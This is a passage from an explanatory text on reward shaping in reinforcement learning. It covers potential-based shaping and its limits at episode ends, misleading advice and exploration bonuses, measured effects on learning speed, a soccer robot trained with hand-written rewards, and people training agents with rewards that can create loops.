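On a ten-by-ten grid, the start is 18 squares from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. Each square gained raises the potential by 1.25, and each square lost lowers it by the same amount. An attempt to move towards the goal gains 0.8 squares on average, so its average shaping reward is 1, which cancels the penalty for the step. The ideal potential would have nearly the same effect. Ng and colleagues also tried a more cautious version with potentials half as large.

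Distance is a poor guide when the agent has to do several things in order. In another of their grids, it had to pick up four numbered flags in sequence before going to the goal. Ng and colleagues guessed the total number of steps, t, and assumed that the five legs of the journey were equally long. An agent that has picked up n flags is on average halfway through its current leg, so its potential is

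Φ(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

With t = 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag, to −5 after the fourth. The potential can be a bad guess without changing the optimal policy, but Wiewiora warns that a poorly chosen one may slow learning.

### Potentials that change with time, history or action

A fixed potential can't adapt to the learner's progress as a trainer does. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the potentials may change during training if the formula becomes

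F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrives in s′. Suppose a state has a potential of 3 when the agent arrives, and the designer raises it to 5 before the agent leaves. The agent received credit for 3, so the charge for leaving must also be 3. The terms then cancel in pairs as before, and all the actions in a state lose the same amount, Φ(s, t). If the designer charged 5, the agent would lose 2 by having visited that state, and it might learn to avoid states whose potentials tend to rise.

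Devlin and Kudenko's proof doesn't require the potentials to settle, although some researchers had argued that they must settle before the agent's behaviour can. Devlin and Kudenko's experiments included random potentials that never settled.

A potential can also depend on where the agent has been. Suppose a robot has to pass through a doorway, and the designer gives the doorway a potential of 1 and every other place 0. Without discounting, the robot earns 1 for stepping into the doorway and loses 1 for stepping out, whether it goes on or turns back. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, found that potentials of this kind don't work well. They replaced the state with the history h, the list of all states visited so far:

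F(h, h′) = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

Their potential is Φ(h) = ηc(h), where c(h) counts the subgoals the agent has reached and η is a number the designer sets. Once the robot has been through the doorway, the count stays at 1, so the robot keeps its credit as it walks on. With γ = 0.99 and η = 1, the shaping reward is then −0.01 per step. The proof still holds because the agent's next action doesn't change the history up to now. Ng and colleagues get the same effect in their grid with flags by making the number of flags part of the state.

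Okudo and Yamada chose subgoals because people can name a few important places on a route even if they can't steer a robot along it. For their navigation tasks, they used a web page to collect subgoals from ten people, half of them computer science students.

Often the designer knows something about actions instead, for instance that a cart should move in the direction its pole is leaning. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the potential to pairs of a state and an action:

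F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. The sum along a path now leaves −Φ(s, a), so shaping lowers the value of each action by that action's own potential, and the order of the actions can change. Suppose going left in some state is really worth 5 and going right 4. An expert recommends left and gives it a potential of 2, with 0 for everything else. With shaping, left is worth only 3 and right is still worth 4, so an agent that simply takes the action with the highest value will go the wrong way because the expert gave good advice.

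To correct for this, the agent adds the potential back when choosing. It compares 3 + 2 with 4 + 0 and goes left. This also makes the advice useful at the beginning, when both learned values are 0 and the agent compares 2 with 0.

Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that designers find these potentials awkward, because recommending an action by raising its potential means penalising the agent for taking it. They wanted designers to specify any reward for following advice and let the program find suitable potentials. While learning the task, their program also learns a potential for each state and action from the negative of the advice reward. Once these potentials settle, the average shaping reward for an action equals the advice reward. They started all the potentials at zero and argued that the agent therefore had nothing to add back.

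Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that this was a mistake. When the shaping rewards are summed along a path, the potential at the time of the choice remains, and by then it has moved away from zero by different amounts for different actions. The converse of the 1999 theorem gives another reason for doubt. If the average shaping reward ends up equal to whatever reward the designer wrote down, the agent is again learning from the task reward plus an arbitrary bonus, and for some tasks that changes the optimal policy.

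Behboudian and colleagues derived the missing correction, but the corrected method no longer sped up learning, even with good advice. They instead proposed biasing the agent's action choices towards the advice at the start of training, then gradually reducing the bias to zero.

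## Where does the guarantee of unchanged behaviour stop?

Potential-based shaping is safe because the shaping rewards cancel along every path. If an episode ends before they have all cancelled, the optimal policy can change. Even when they do all cancel, the theorem covers only optimal policies, and training may stop long before the agent finds one.

### Episodes that end

After n steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it started, but its actions affect where it finishes. For example, if an episode ends when the agent leaves a room by one of two exits, γ is 1 and the starting potential is 0, the shaping rewards add up to the potential of the exit it takes.

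| Exit | Task reward | Potential of the exit | Total with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Right | 8 | 5 | 13 |

Without shaping the agent should go left, and with shaping it should go right. If the task continued, the agent would lose the 5 it gained when it moved to a state with a potential of 0, but the episode is over. Grześ gives a more extreme example. One exit gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, an agent with any discount factor above about 0.1 should choose the exit that gives no reward.

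Grześ earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the final step, but this only moves the problem back a step. Suppose the right exit lies at the end of a corridor with a potential of 5. The agent earns 5 for entering the corridor and never loses it, so the total is still 13. Setting the potential of every final state to 0 fixes this. The agent then earns 5 on entering the corridor and loses 5 on leaving through the exit, so the right exit is worth 8 again.

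A time limit can also end an episode, whatever state the agent is in. Suppose reaching a goal earns a reward of 1, the goal has a potential of 0 and the square beside it has a potential of 1.5. An agent that starts in a state with a potential of 0 and enters the goal gets a total of 1. If it stands beside the goal until time runs out, it gets 1.5. To prevent this, the designer has to count the potential as 0 in whatever state the agent occupies when the episode ends. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue, because potentials may change during training.

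The one exception is that, without discounting, all final states can share the same potential if every episode ends in one of them, because this adds the same amount to every episode's total reward. With discounting, the amount depends on the length of the path. At γ = 0.99, a shared final potential of 5 adds about 4.5 to a 10-step path but only about 3 to a 50-step path, so the agent has an extra reason to finish early.

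The mistake can also mislead agents that learn together. In a game that Grześ analyses, the first of two agents can secure 9 for both of them with its opening move. Otherwise they each make one more choice, and both get 10 if the choices match and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, they have no reason to settle on −10, because the first agent could take the 9 instead. But if the −10 outcome has a final potential of 25, shaping raises its value to 15, more than anything else in the game. The worst outcome is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

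### A potential is a first guess

Wiewiora proved what potential-based shaping does during training, before the agent has found an optimal policy. His proof is about Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just experienced, in proportion to

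δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Two learners go through the same experiences. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with a table of zeros. The second receives no shaping rewards, but its table starts with Φ(s) for every action in state s. In the earlier ring of four states, moving from A to B gives a reward of −1, the potentials of A and B are 0 and 3, and γ is 0.99. The first learner calculates δ = −1 + 2.97 + 0 − 0 = 1.97, and the second calculates δ = −1 + 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 1.97.

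Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount at every step, so the second table stays higher than the first by exactly Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for all the actions in a state, the differences between actions are the same in both tables. Almost all the usual ways of choosing actions depend only on these differences, even those that sometimes explore at random. With any of these methods, the two learners behave identically throughout training.

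So for this kind of learner, a potential is a first guess at the values. Q-learning can find the optimal values from any first guess if it gets enough experience, which also shows why potentials don't change the optimal policy. Treating the potential as a first guess also explains the rule about final states. A final state is worth 0, and the agent takes no actions there, so it would never correct a different guess.

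A poor guess can make learning very slow, though. If the values start too low, the first action the agent tries may turn out better than expected, so the agent repeats it and rarely tries the others. Wiewiora notes that the time to find the goal even once may then grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the values start too high, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent moves on to one it hasn't tried. In tasks without chance outcomes, the time to find the goal then grows only polynomially.

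Good potentials may have no effect on an agent that plans. The R-max algorithm builds a model of its task from experience and finds the best plan in that model. It assumes that unfamiliar states have the highest possible value, and its plans end when they reach one. If these states have a potential of 0, as final states should, the agent makes the same plans with shaping as without. Grześ shows that a designer who wants to guide R-max has to give unfamiliar states potentials above 0 until the agent knows them, after which the usual rule applies.

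### The right potential with the wrong starting values

The optimal values should be ideal potentials, since they give every right move a shaped reward of 0. Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested them in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, using a 25 by 25 grid with a task reward only at the goal. An agent whose table started at 0 learned quickly, although its performance took much longer to settle. Agents whose tables started at 1 or −1 still hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps.

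The first update explains the difference. If all the estimates start at Q₀, an action's estimate rises only if its shaped reward R′ satisfies R′ + γQ₀ > Q₀, or

R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = −1, the threshold is −0.05. Twenty squares from the goal, a step in the wrong direction has a shaped reward of about −0.04, which is above the threshold, so the agent raises its estimate for that step and tends to repeat it. With Q₀ = 1, the threshold is 0.05, so even the right moves lose value and the agent has to try everything many times. With Q₀ = 0, a right move keeps its estimate of 0, the same as an action the agent has never tried. Lowering the starting values by 0.01 was enough to separate the right move from an untried one.

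Designers can fill a table with any values they like, but the starting values of a neural network are hard to control. Müller and Kudenko therefore change the potentials instead. Adding the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the final ones adds b to every shaping reward, apart from the one that ends the episode. The ranking of the states stays the same. To cancel the effect of the starting values and of a constant task reward r per step, they choose

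b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

They tested this on grids using a table, and on two standard control tasks using neural networks. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out.

| Task | Reward per step | Potential | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a reward of 1 at the goal | 0 | Closeness to the goal | Only the matching b led to the best route within 250,000 steps |
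| Grid with a penalty per step | −1 | Closeness to the goal | Only the matching b worked, and not in every run |
| Cart Pole | +1 | How upright the pole is | b of 0 or less beat learning without shaping, b above 0 failed |
| Mountain Car | −1 | Speed | Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 did best |

The failures on the second grid come from the rule that final states keep a potential of 0. With Q₀ = 0 and a penalty of 1 per step, b is 1, which lowers the other potentials by 20 at γ = 0.95. Any step that ends the episode therefore earns about 20, even if the agent has only run out of time. Some agents kept returning to a square where time had run out before. The same effect probably explains the failures in Cart Pole, where γ is 0.99. There, b = 1 lowers the potentials by 100, so dropping the pole earns about 100 at once. Balancing the pole is still the optimal policy,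 but an untrained agent first discovers the reward for dropping it.

Discounting can also make the shaping reward for a small improvement negative. If a robot's potential rises from 50 to 50.4 at γ = 0.99, it receives 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1. From 50, the potential has to rise by more than about 0.5 in one step for the reward to be positive. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem with potentials that grow exponentially, so that the smallest rewarded improvement is the same everywhere.

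### Advice that pays for the wrong moves

The program that converts advice rewards into potentials seemed to work when Harutyunyan and colleagues tested it. They used a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and rewarded the agent for moving right or down. When they added this reward directly to the task reward, the agent found a loop and got worse over time. When they used the program to convert the reward, the agent learned faster than one without advice. But the advice was good, so following it didn't conflict with the task.

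Behboudian and colleagues tried bad advice. On a grid of two by two squares, entering the goal paid 1 and ended the episode, and an "expert" paid 1 for every move away from the goal. With γ = 0.3, an agent beside the goal gets 1 by entering. Once the learned potentials have settled, the shaping reward is the same as the expert's payment, so stepping away and back for ever gives

1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … ≈ 1.10

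The agent should therefore never enter. In the experiment, agents using the conversion did fail to learn the shortest route, even when Behboudian and colleagues made them explore more.

The corrected method adds each action's current potential back to its learned value, whereas the original method added the starting potential, which was 0. In the small grid, the potential for stepping away settles at about −1.10. Adding it back reduces the value of endless circling from 1.10 to 0, its true value, and the agent enters the goal.

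This correction spoils good advice because the potentials of recommended actions become more negative as the agent learns. Suppose an action's potential was −0.4 when it affected the agent's estimate and has since dropped to −0.9. The advice has added 0.4 to the estimate, but the correction now subtracts 0.9, so the agent is less likely to choose the recommended action than if it had received no advice. In the small grid, good advice with this correction slowed learning.

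In the alternative that Behboudian and colleagues proposed, the agent learns Q from the task reward alone and learns Φ separately from the negative of the advice. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent acts on Q alone, so bad advice can only delay its learning. On the large grid and in a pole-balancing task, the agent learned faster with good advice than without advice. Fading out the advice resembles an animal trainer's decision to stop rewarding an early step, except that the schedule here is fixed in advance.

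The schedule matters, however, and Behboudian and colleagues chose it by trying several values of C and keeping the best. In the small grid, the best value was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good her advice is can't choose between them so easily. She also has to leave the agent enough training after the advice ends to correct what the advice taught it.

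### Bonuses for exploring

When rewards are very sparse, designers often give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. This is a form of intrinsic motivation, in which the reward comes from the agent's own learning instead of from the task. The bonus for a state shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with that state, so its size depends on the whole history of training. The bonus may also distort behaviour by keeping the agent in front of a source of random images, such as a noisy television, because the agent can never learn to predict what comes next.

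*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts intrinsic motivation bonuses into potential-based form. The agent collects bonuses throughout an episode, and the method subtracts them all on the last step. In two small test environments, this kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could also speed up training.

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent can play for a long time without scoring. The method failed completely because of discounting. To cancel a bonus of 1 from the start of an episode, a deduction n steps later has to be 1/γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, this is about 600 after 640 steps, the length of the longest episodes in an environment where the method had worked. Episodes of Montezuma's Revenge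 can last 4,500 steps, and the deduction then exceeds 10¹⁹. The agents soon stopped moving and never scored a point.

Subtracting each bonus one step later avoids the explosion, but those agents scored less than agents with the ordinary bonus, which lacks the guarantee. Fading the bonus to zero by the middle of training worked well at first, but scores dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and didn't recover.

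Forbes and colleagues propose changing the bonus only when it would reverse the agent's choice. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task rewards and future bonuses. Suppose one action would bring 10 in task rewards and 1 in bonuses, and another 8 and 4. The totals are 11 and 12, so the bonuses make the worse action look better. The method cuts the second action's bonus by slightly more than 1 and leaves the rest. If the second action had brought only 2 in bonuses, the method would have changed nothing.

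Potential-based conversions remove more than this, because they make the total bonus the same whatever the agent does next. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward only doubles every reward, which is harmless and may be informative. Converting that bonus into potential-based form would remove most of the information, while the new method leaves the bonus unchanged.

With 20 runs per version, the new method scored higher than fading and both kinds of repayment. One version, which phases in the corrections because the early estimates are poor, also beat the ordinary bonus (p = 0.038). This evidence is modest because it comes from one game and the best of three versions. Unlike the original theorem, the new method's proof also assumes that the values are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that changing one action would clearly improve. A designer using potentials doesn't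 need to know the values, but the new method's guarantee depends on estimates that the agent is still learning.

### Should the agent learn from the task reward at all?

All these methods keep the task reward as the goal, even when it is faulty, like the score in CoastRunners. But even a correct task reward may be the wrong one to learn from. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, begins with evidence from animals. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. Evolution probably made exploration rewarding in itself because it helped animals survive and reproduce, even though a particular act of exploring may do neither.

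Singh and colleagues suggest designing rewards in the same way. The designer writes a fitness function, which measures how well the agent has done, then searches for the reward function that leads a particular learner to the highest average fitness across the environments it may face. This reward doesn't need to have the same optimal policies as the fitness function. An agent that always found the optimal policy would gain nothing from a different reward, but real agents have limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed rewards can partly make up for these limits.

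Consider a robot that can reach its goal in 10 steps along the edge of a drop or in 14 steps by a safe route. Each step earns a reward of −1, and falling earns −100 and ends the episode. If the robot makes no mistakes, the edge route is better. But the robot keeps exploring, so at each step along the edge it has a 1 per cent chance of stepping off. On average it scores about −19 on this route, compared with about −14 on the safe one. Q-learning still gives the edge route a higher value, because it estimates values as if the robot will always take the best action from then on.

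A penalty of 0.5 for each step along the edge raises the total penalty for that route to 15, and the robot switches to the safe one. The added penalty changes the optimal policy, and the robot does better on the original task because of it. Potential-based shaping can't produce this improvement, because it lowers the return of both routes by the same amount.

One good reply to this argument is that the search needs an explicit fitness function, and a designer who would write a faulty task reward may well put the same fault into that function. The search would then find the reward that teaches the wrong behaviour most effectively. Another is that the reward it finds suits only the learner it was made for. If the designer switches off the robot's exploration after training, the edge becomes the better route again, but the robot still takes four unnecessary steps each time.

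Searching also takes a lot of computation if the designer has to train the agent from scratch with every candidate reward. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, reduce this computation by improving the reward in small steps while the agent is running. But some limits on an agent don't call for a different task reward. For example, an agent that can look only one step ahead will still act optimally if the potentials equal the optimal values. The robot at the edge does need a different reward, because it has trouble carrying out the optimal policy and no potential can prevent it from slipping.

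## How much faster does shaping make learning?

A potential can't improve the optimal policy, so designers add one in the hope that it will reduce training. Ng, Harada and Russell tested whether it does in their two grid worlds. On the plain grid, they compared a learner without shaping, one with the potential −d/0.8, where d is the distance to the goal, and one with half that potential.

Without shaping, every step has a reward of −1 whichever way the agent goes, whereas shaping gives good and bad moves different average rewards from the first attempt. The table gives these averages for squares away from the walls, and the value of the starting square on a ten-by-ten grid.

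| Potential | Average reward for trying to move closer | Average reward for trying to move away | Value of the starting square |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | about −22.5 |
| Half | −0.5 | −1.5 | about −11.25 |
| Full | 0 | −2 | about 0 |

Suppose all the agent's estimates start at 0. With the full potential, the estimate for a move towards the goal stays at about 0, while a move away soon looks worse. With half the potential, a move towards the goal still looks better than a move away, but worse than a move the agent hasn't tried, so the agent spends longer trying the alternatives. Without shaping, the agent can't tell the moves apart until it has learned something about the squares they lead to.

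Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and colleagues with showing that shaping speeds up learning, but point out that researchers had hardly analysed which shaping rewards speed it up and which slow it down.

### Searching fewer steps ahead

In the grid with flags, the simpler of the two potentials that Klassen describes changes only when the agent picks up a flag. If the journey takes 50 steps, the agent gets a sign of progress about every 10 steps, so it faces five short searches instead of one long one. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned potential.

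Laud and DeJong use the term "reward horizon" for how far ahead an agent has to look. The horizon is H if, in any state the optimal policy visits, the rewards from the next H steps are enough to identify the best next action with a reasonable amount of experience. In the 20-choice task, rewarding each correct choice cuts the horizon from 20 to 1.

The horizon matters because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with it. With four actions per state and no chance outcomes, there are 4 plans for a horizon of 1, 1,024 for a horizon of 5 and 1,048,576 for a horizon of 10. If outcomes are partly random, the agent also has to try each plan several times. To pick the better of two plans with a given confidence, it needs about

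n = (z√(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (μ₁ − μ₂))²

trials of each, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average returns, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 5, that makes 136 trials. A shaping reward that doubled the difference without adding noise would reduce this to 34.

Laud and DeJong built a simple algorithm around this idea. In each new state, it tries every H-step plan until it can choose a first action. It then fixes that action and moves on, stopping after enough consecutive episodes without meeting a new state. They proved that its learning time grows exponentially with H, but only slightly faster than linearly with the number of states it needs to learn, and doesn't depend on the total number of states. On a deterministic 50-by-50 grid, for example, a shortest route between opposite corners passes through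 only 99 of the 2,500 squares.

A large task can still be slow to learn, because learning time also depends on how hard the necessary states are to reach. If the agent reaches one of them in only one episode in 1,000, it may need thousands of episodes to learn what to do there, even if the horizon is short.

The proof covers only this algorithm, so Laud and DeJong tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker. The walker had to go as far as possible in a fixed time, enough for about 30 actions. They used the best shaping reward from their earlier work in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* and varied how often the walker received it. The table shows when the average distance over ten runs first reached 11 metres.

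| When the walker receives a shaping reward | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

Shaping after every action made learning five times as fast, a much smaller gain than the exponential bound might suggest. Q-learning doesn't work through every possible plan, so a longer horizon needn't slow it down as much as the bound allows.

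Some of the slowdown may have come from smaller rewards rather than the delay. At the end of each interval, the walker received the average of the shaping rewards instead of their sum, so with an interval of 15 actions it received only about a fifteenth as much shaping reward in total.

### Which states can the agent skip?

An agent without shaping can keep track of where it has been and prefer unfamiliar states, instead of exploring at random. Suppose there are two corridors, each with the goal at one end, 50 steps from the start. In the single corridor, the agent starts at the closed end. In the double corridor, it starts in the middle, and the other end, also 50 steps away, is empty.

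| Way of exploring | Average steps to the goal, single corridor | Average steps to the goal, double corridor |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Always towards unvisited squares | 50 | 100 |
| Following a correct hint | 50 | 50 |

Most of the speedup comes from exploring systematically. In the single corridor a hint adds nothing, and in the double corridor it only keeps the agent from sometimes trying the wrong end first. A designer who compares shaping with random exploration would therefore overestimate how much the hint helps.

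Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, analyse the rest of the saving. Even the best general method of exploration may have to visit every state at least once, they argue, unless it has some prior knowledge about the task. They give the learner a rough estimate W(s) of the optimal value V(s) of each state, and assume that

V(s) ≤ βW(s)

for every state and some number β of at least 1. The estimate may be too low, but multiplying it by β must always give a ceiling on the true value.

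Gupta and colleagues start with a standard method, in which the learner builds a model of the task and adds an exploration bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. They modify this method by scaling the bonus by W, so that the learner spends less effort on unpromising states, and by capping estimated values at βW.

Suppose the best action in some state has a value of 0.8. Another action earns nothing immediately and leads to a state with an estimate of 0.4. If β is 1.5, that state can't be worth more than 0.6, so the learner can soon drop the action and ignore every state it could reach only through it. But if β is 2.5, the state could be worth as much as 1, so the learner has to keep exploring.

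A single bad estimate can raise β, and with it the ceiling on every other state. If a state is worth 0.5 and the designer estimates it at 0.2, β must be at least 2.5.

Gupta and colleagues state the saving in terms of regret, the total reward the learner misses by not following an optimal policy from the beginning. Over T episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the main part of their upper bound is roughly

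HβM√(S′AT)

where M is the largest estimate W, A is the number of actions, and S′ is the number of states the learner can't rule out. The other terms grow only with the logarithm of T. Without the estimates, the bound has the full number of states in place of S′ and the episode length H in place of βM.

Dividing by T gives the average loss per episode. Bringing this below a fixed level requires a number of episodes proportional to S′(βM)². Ruling out half the states therefore halves the number of episodes that the bound requires. Doubling β quadruples that number and may also leave more states to explore. Actual learning times may change by less than this guarantee does.

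The method doesn't add γW(s′) − W(s) to the task reward, so the result doesn't guarantee the same saving for Q-learning with a potential. Unlike potentials, the method may also cause the learner to abandon the best route permanently if the ceiling is too low somewhere along it.

The researchers tested the method in small mazes where only the goal gives a reward. They made the estimates by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, which a designer who doesn't know those values couldn't do. The learner with both changes generally had the lowest regret. The ceiling alone usually helped more than the scaled bonus alone. The gain was much larger in a double corridor than in a single one, as expected from the calculation above.

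### Potentials that mislead

In the same mazes, β values of 1.2 and 1.5 made little difference to the result, but very large values slowed learning. On an open grid, where many routes led to the goal, poor estimates did little harm unless they were very poor. In the corridors, poor estimates along the few available routes held the learner back considerably.

Potentials that point the wrong way are worse than ones that are only inaccurate. If a goal lies just behind a wall, a potential based on straight-line distance will be high in the dead end in front of the wall. Wiewiora showed that in Q-learning a potential acts as a first guess at the values, so the agent has to unlearn the mistake. If each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards what the agent has just experienced, an estimate that starts 10 too high needs at least 22 updates to come within 1 of the truth, and the agent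 has to make these corrections for many actions in the dead end. The optimal policy is still the same, but the agent may never learn it if training is limited.

A wrong hint would do less harm to the agent in the double corridor. If the agent used the hint only to decide which end to visit first, a wrong one would make it take 150 steps instead of an average of 100. So the harm depends on both how wrong the hint is and how readily the learner gives it up.

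### The soccer robot that stood still

Gupta and colleagues remark that practical systems rarely use potential-based shaping. Designers usually write rewards by hand, even though such rewards may change the optimal policy. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) wrote rewards by hand for a 51-centimetre humanoid robot that learned one-against-one soccer in simulation before playing on a real pitch.

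The researchers first trained one policy to get up from the ground and another to score against an untrained opponent. They then trained a single agent for the whole game, at first pulling its behaviour towards these two policies. To test whether this preparation was necessary, they also trained agents without it. Agents whose rewards depended only on goals scored and conceded learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg, but never learned to get up. Agents that also received shaping rewards for walking forward and approaching the ball, and a penalty for being on the ground, got up but then stood still and never scored.

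Haarnoja and colleagues conclude that exploration was too difficult when the agent had to learn both skills at once. The penalty for being on the ground may also have made walking too risky while the robot still fell often. The robot acts 40 times a second. Suppose it loses 1 point for each time step on the ground, gains 0.1 for each time step of walking and needs two seconds to get up. Each fall then loses it 80 points, as much as it gains in 20 seconds of walking. If it falls more than once per 20 seconds of walking, it scores higher by standing still.

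With both the preparation and the shaping rewards, the real robot walked at 0.57 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for a scripted controller that the researchers had tuned. Given ten seconds to get up and score, it succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts. The shaping rewards helped a system that could already stand and kick, but without those skills the shaped agents scored fewer goals than the ones that rolled.

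The robot also learned some things from the outcome of the game alone. In all ten trials, when an opponent had the ball, the robot walked to a position between the ball and its own goal before approaching. Nobody had specified this tactic. The agent trained against earlier copies of itself, starting with weak ones, so it probably conceded goals often enough to learn from them.

Some of the shaping rewards had little to do with learning speed. Early policies kicked and ran so hard that they broke gears in the real robot's knees, and they leaned so far forward that the robot often fell over. The researchers penalised high forces on the knees and rewarded an upright posture. Comparing learning times in simulation would miss this benefit, because simulated knees don't break.

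### What the designer spends

Haarnoja and colleagues found the weights for their rewards through an extensive search. Counting only the final training run leaves out that search. Suppose shaping reduces training from 7,000 episodes to 1,400, as it did for the two-legged walker. If the designer tries five versions of the reward before she finds the good one, and trains all six for 1,400 episodes each, she has used 8,400 episodes, more than the 7,000 needed without shaping.

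The search can still be worthwhile if she reuses the reward for many later runs, or if the unshaped learner has almost no chance of succeeding. In the 20-choice task, the designer could try thousands of bad rewards at 40 attempts each and still use fewer attempts than the unshaped learner. The most she can save is the time the learner would have taken without her help. That time depends on how far away the first useful reward is and how well the learner explores. How much of it she saves depends on whether her hints are right where a wrong move is hard to undo.

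## What happens when a person or another model hands out the rewards?

Most of the designers described so far wrote a reward function before training and found out afterwards what it taught. Skinner instead watched his pigeon and decided from second to second what to reward. A person can train a program in the same way, by pressing one key for good and another for bad while it runs. This lets her teach a task she couldn't describe in a formula and react when the program does something unexpected. But the program still has to turn her key presses into a policy, and it can go badly wrong if it treats them as ordinary rewards to be maximised.

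### Rewarding a program by hand

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a system for training an agent with rewards from a person. TAMER uses the trainer's key presses to learn a function H(s, a), which predicts how she will reward action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Because people need a moment to react, TAMER can spread the reward from each key press over the last few actions instead of crediting only the latest one.

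TAMER chooses actions based only on the trainer's next expected reaction, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone reason that the trainer has already considered an action's consequences when she judges it. A chess teacher, for instance, can call a move bad without waiting for the pupil to lose the game.

In the game Tetris, people trained TAMER agents to clear about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best automatic methods of the time cleared almost no lines in their first few games, but after thousands of games they cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game. A human trainer can therefore help an agent avoid many early failures, but an agent that relies entirely on her judgement is limited by how well she can judge.

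TAMER also avoids reward loops because it looks only one step ahead. In each state it compares the rewards for the actions available there, so it gains nothing by going back to collect a reward again. A generous trainer doesn't cause a problem either, because adding 0.5 to every reward doesn't change which action is best.

Generous rewards cause problems for a program that looks further ahead. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone reported that people give more positive reward than negative. Suppose a trainer's rewards average 0.2 per step even while the program wanders. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, wandering forever has a return of 20, while reaching the goal ends the episode and any further reward. A program that maximises its return should therefore stay away from the goal.

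### Trainers who praise every correct step

One explanation for these loops is that people mean their rewards as feedback on the learner's actions. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) contrasts two ways a dog might interpret a biscuit, as something to get more of or as a message that its last action was correct. A trainer who expects the dog to maximise biscuits has to avoid creating loops, but one who is sending messages doesn't.

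To find out what people expect, they asked participants to train virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner and should walk up two tiles and right two tiles to a house, staying out of a garden that fills the four tiles at the bottom right. After each step, the participant moves a slider that runs from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

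Suppose a trainer praises each correct step, which is worth 0.5, and scolds each wrong one, which is worth −0.5. A dog can walk up, up and right along the path, then down and down through the garden, then left to where it started. The trainer praises four of these six steps, including the one that leaves the garden, and scolds the other two, so each lap earns 1. At γ = 0.99, the return is about 17 for circling forever and about 2 for walking to the house.

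In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 single steps, each taken by a different dog. On average, their ratings for the six steps of the loop added up to 1.20, and 36 of the 39 gave a positive total. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) analysed the same data in more detail in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* and found that, at γ = 0.99, the ratings of 38 participants would have led a reward-maximising dog into some loop.

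Of the 39 participants, 35 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. The loop contains the same mixture, which suggests that most of them didn't expect the scoldings to outweigh the praise and put the dog off the loop. The kind of reward made little difference. When Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a scale with only physical consequences, from shocks to biscuits, 36 created a loop. Another 40 people had a scale with only words, and 35 of them created one.

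About 15 of the original participants mostly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. If each such step earns 0.5, a dog that walks back and forth on the path forever has a return of 50 at γ = 0.99. Most of these 16 participants had mentioned the house when they described the task, so they probably hadn't misunderstood it. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

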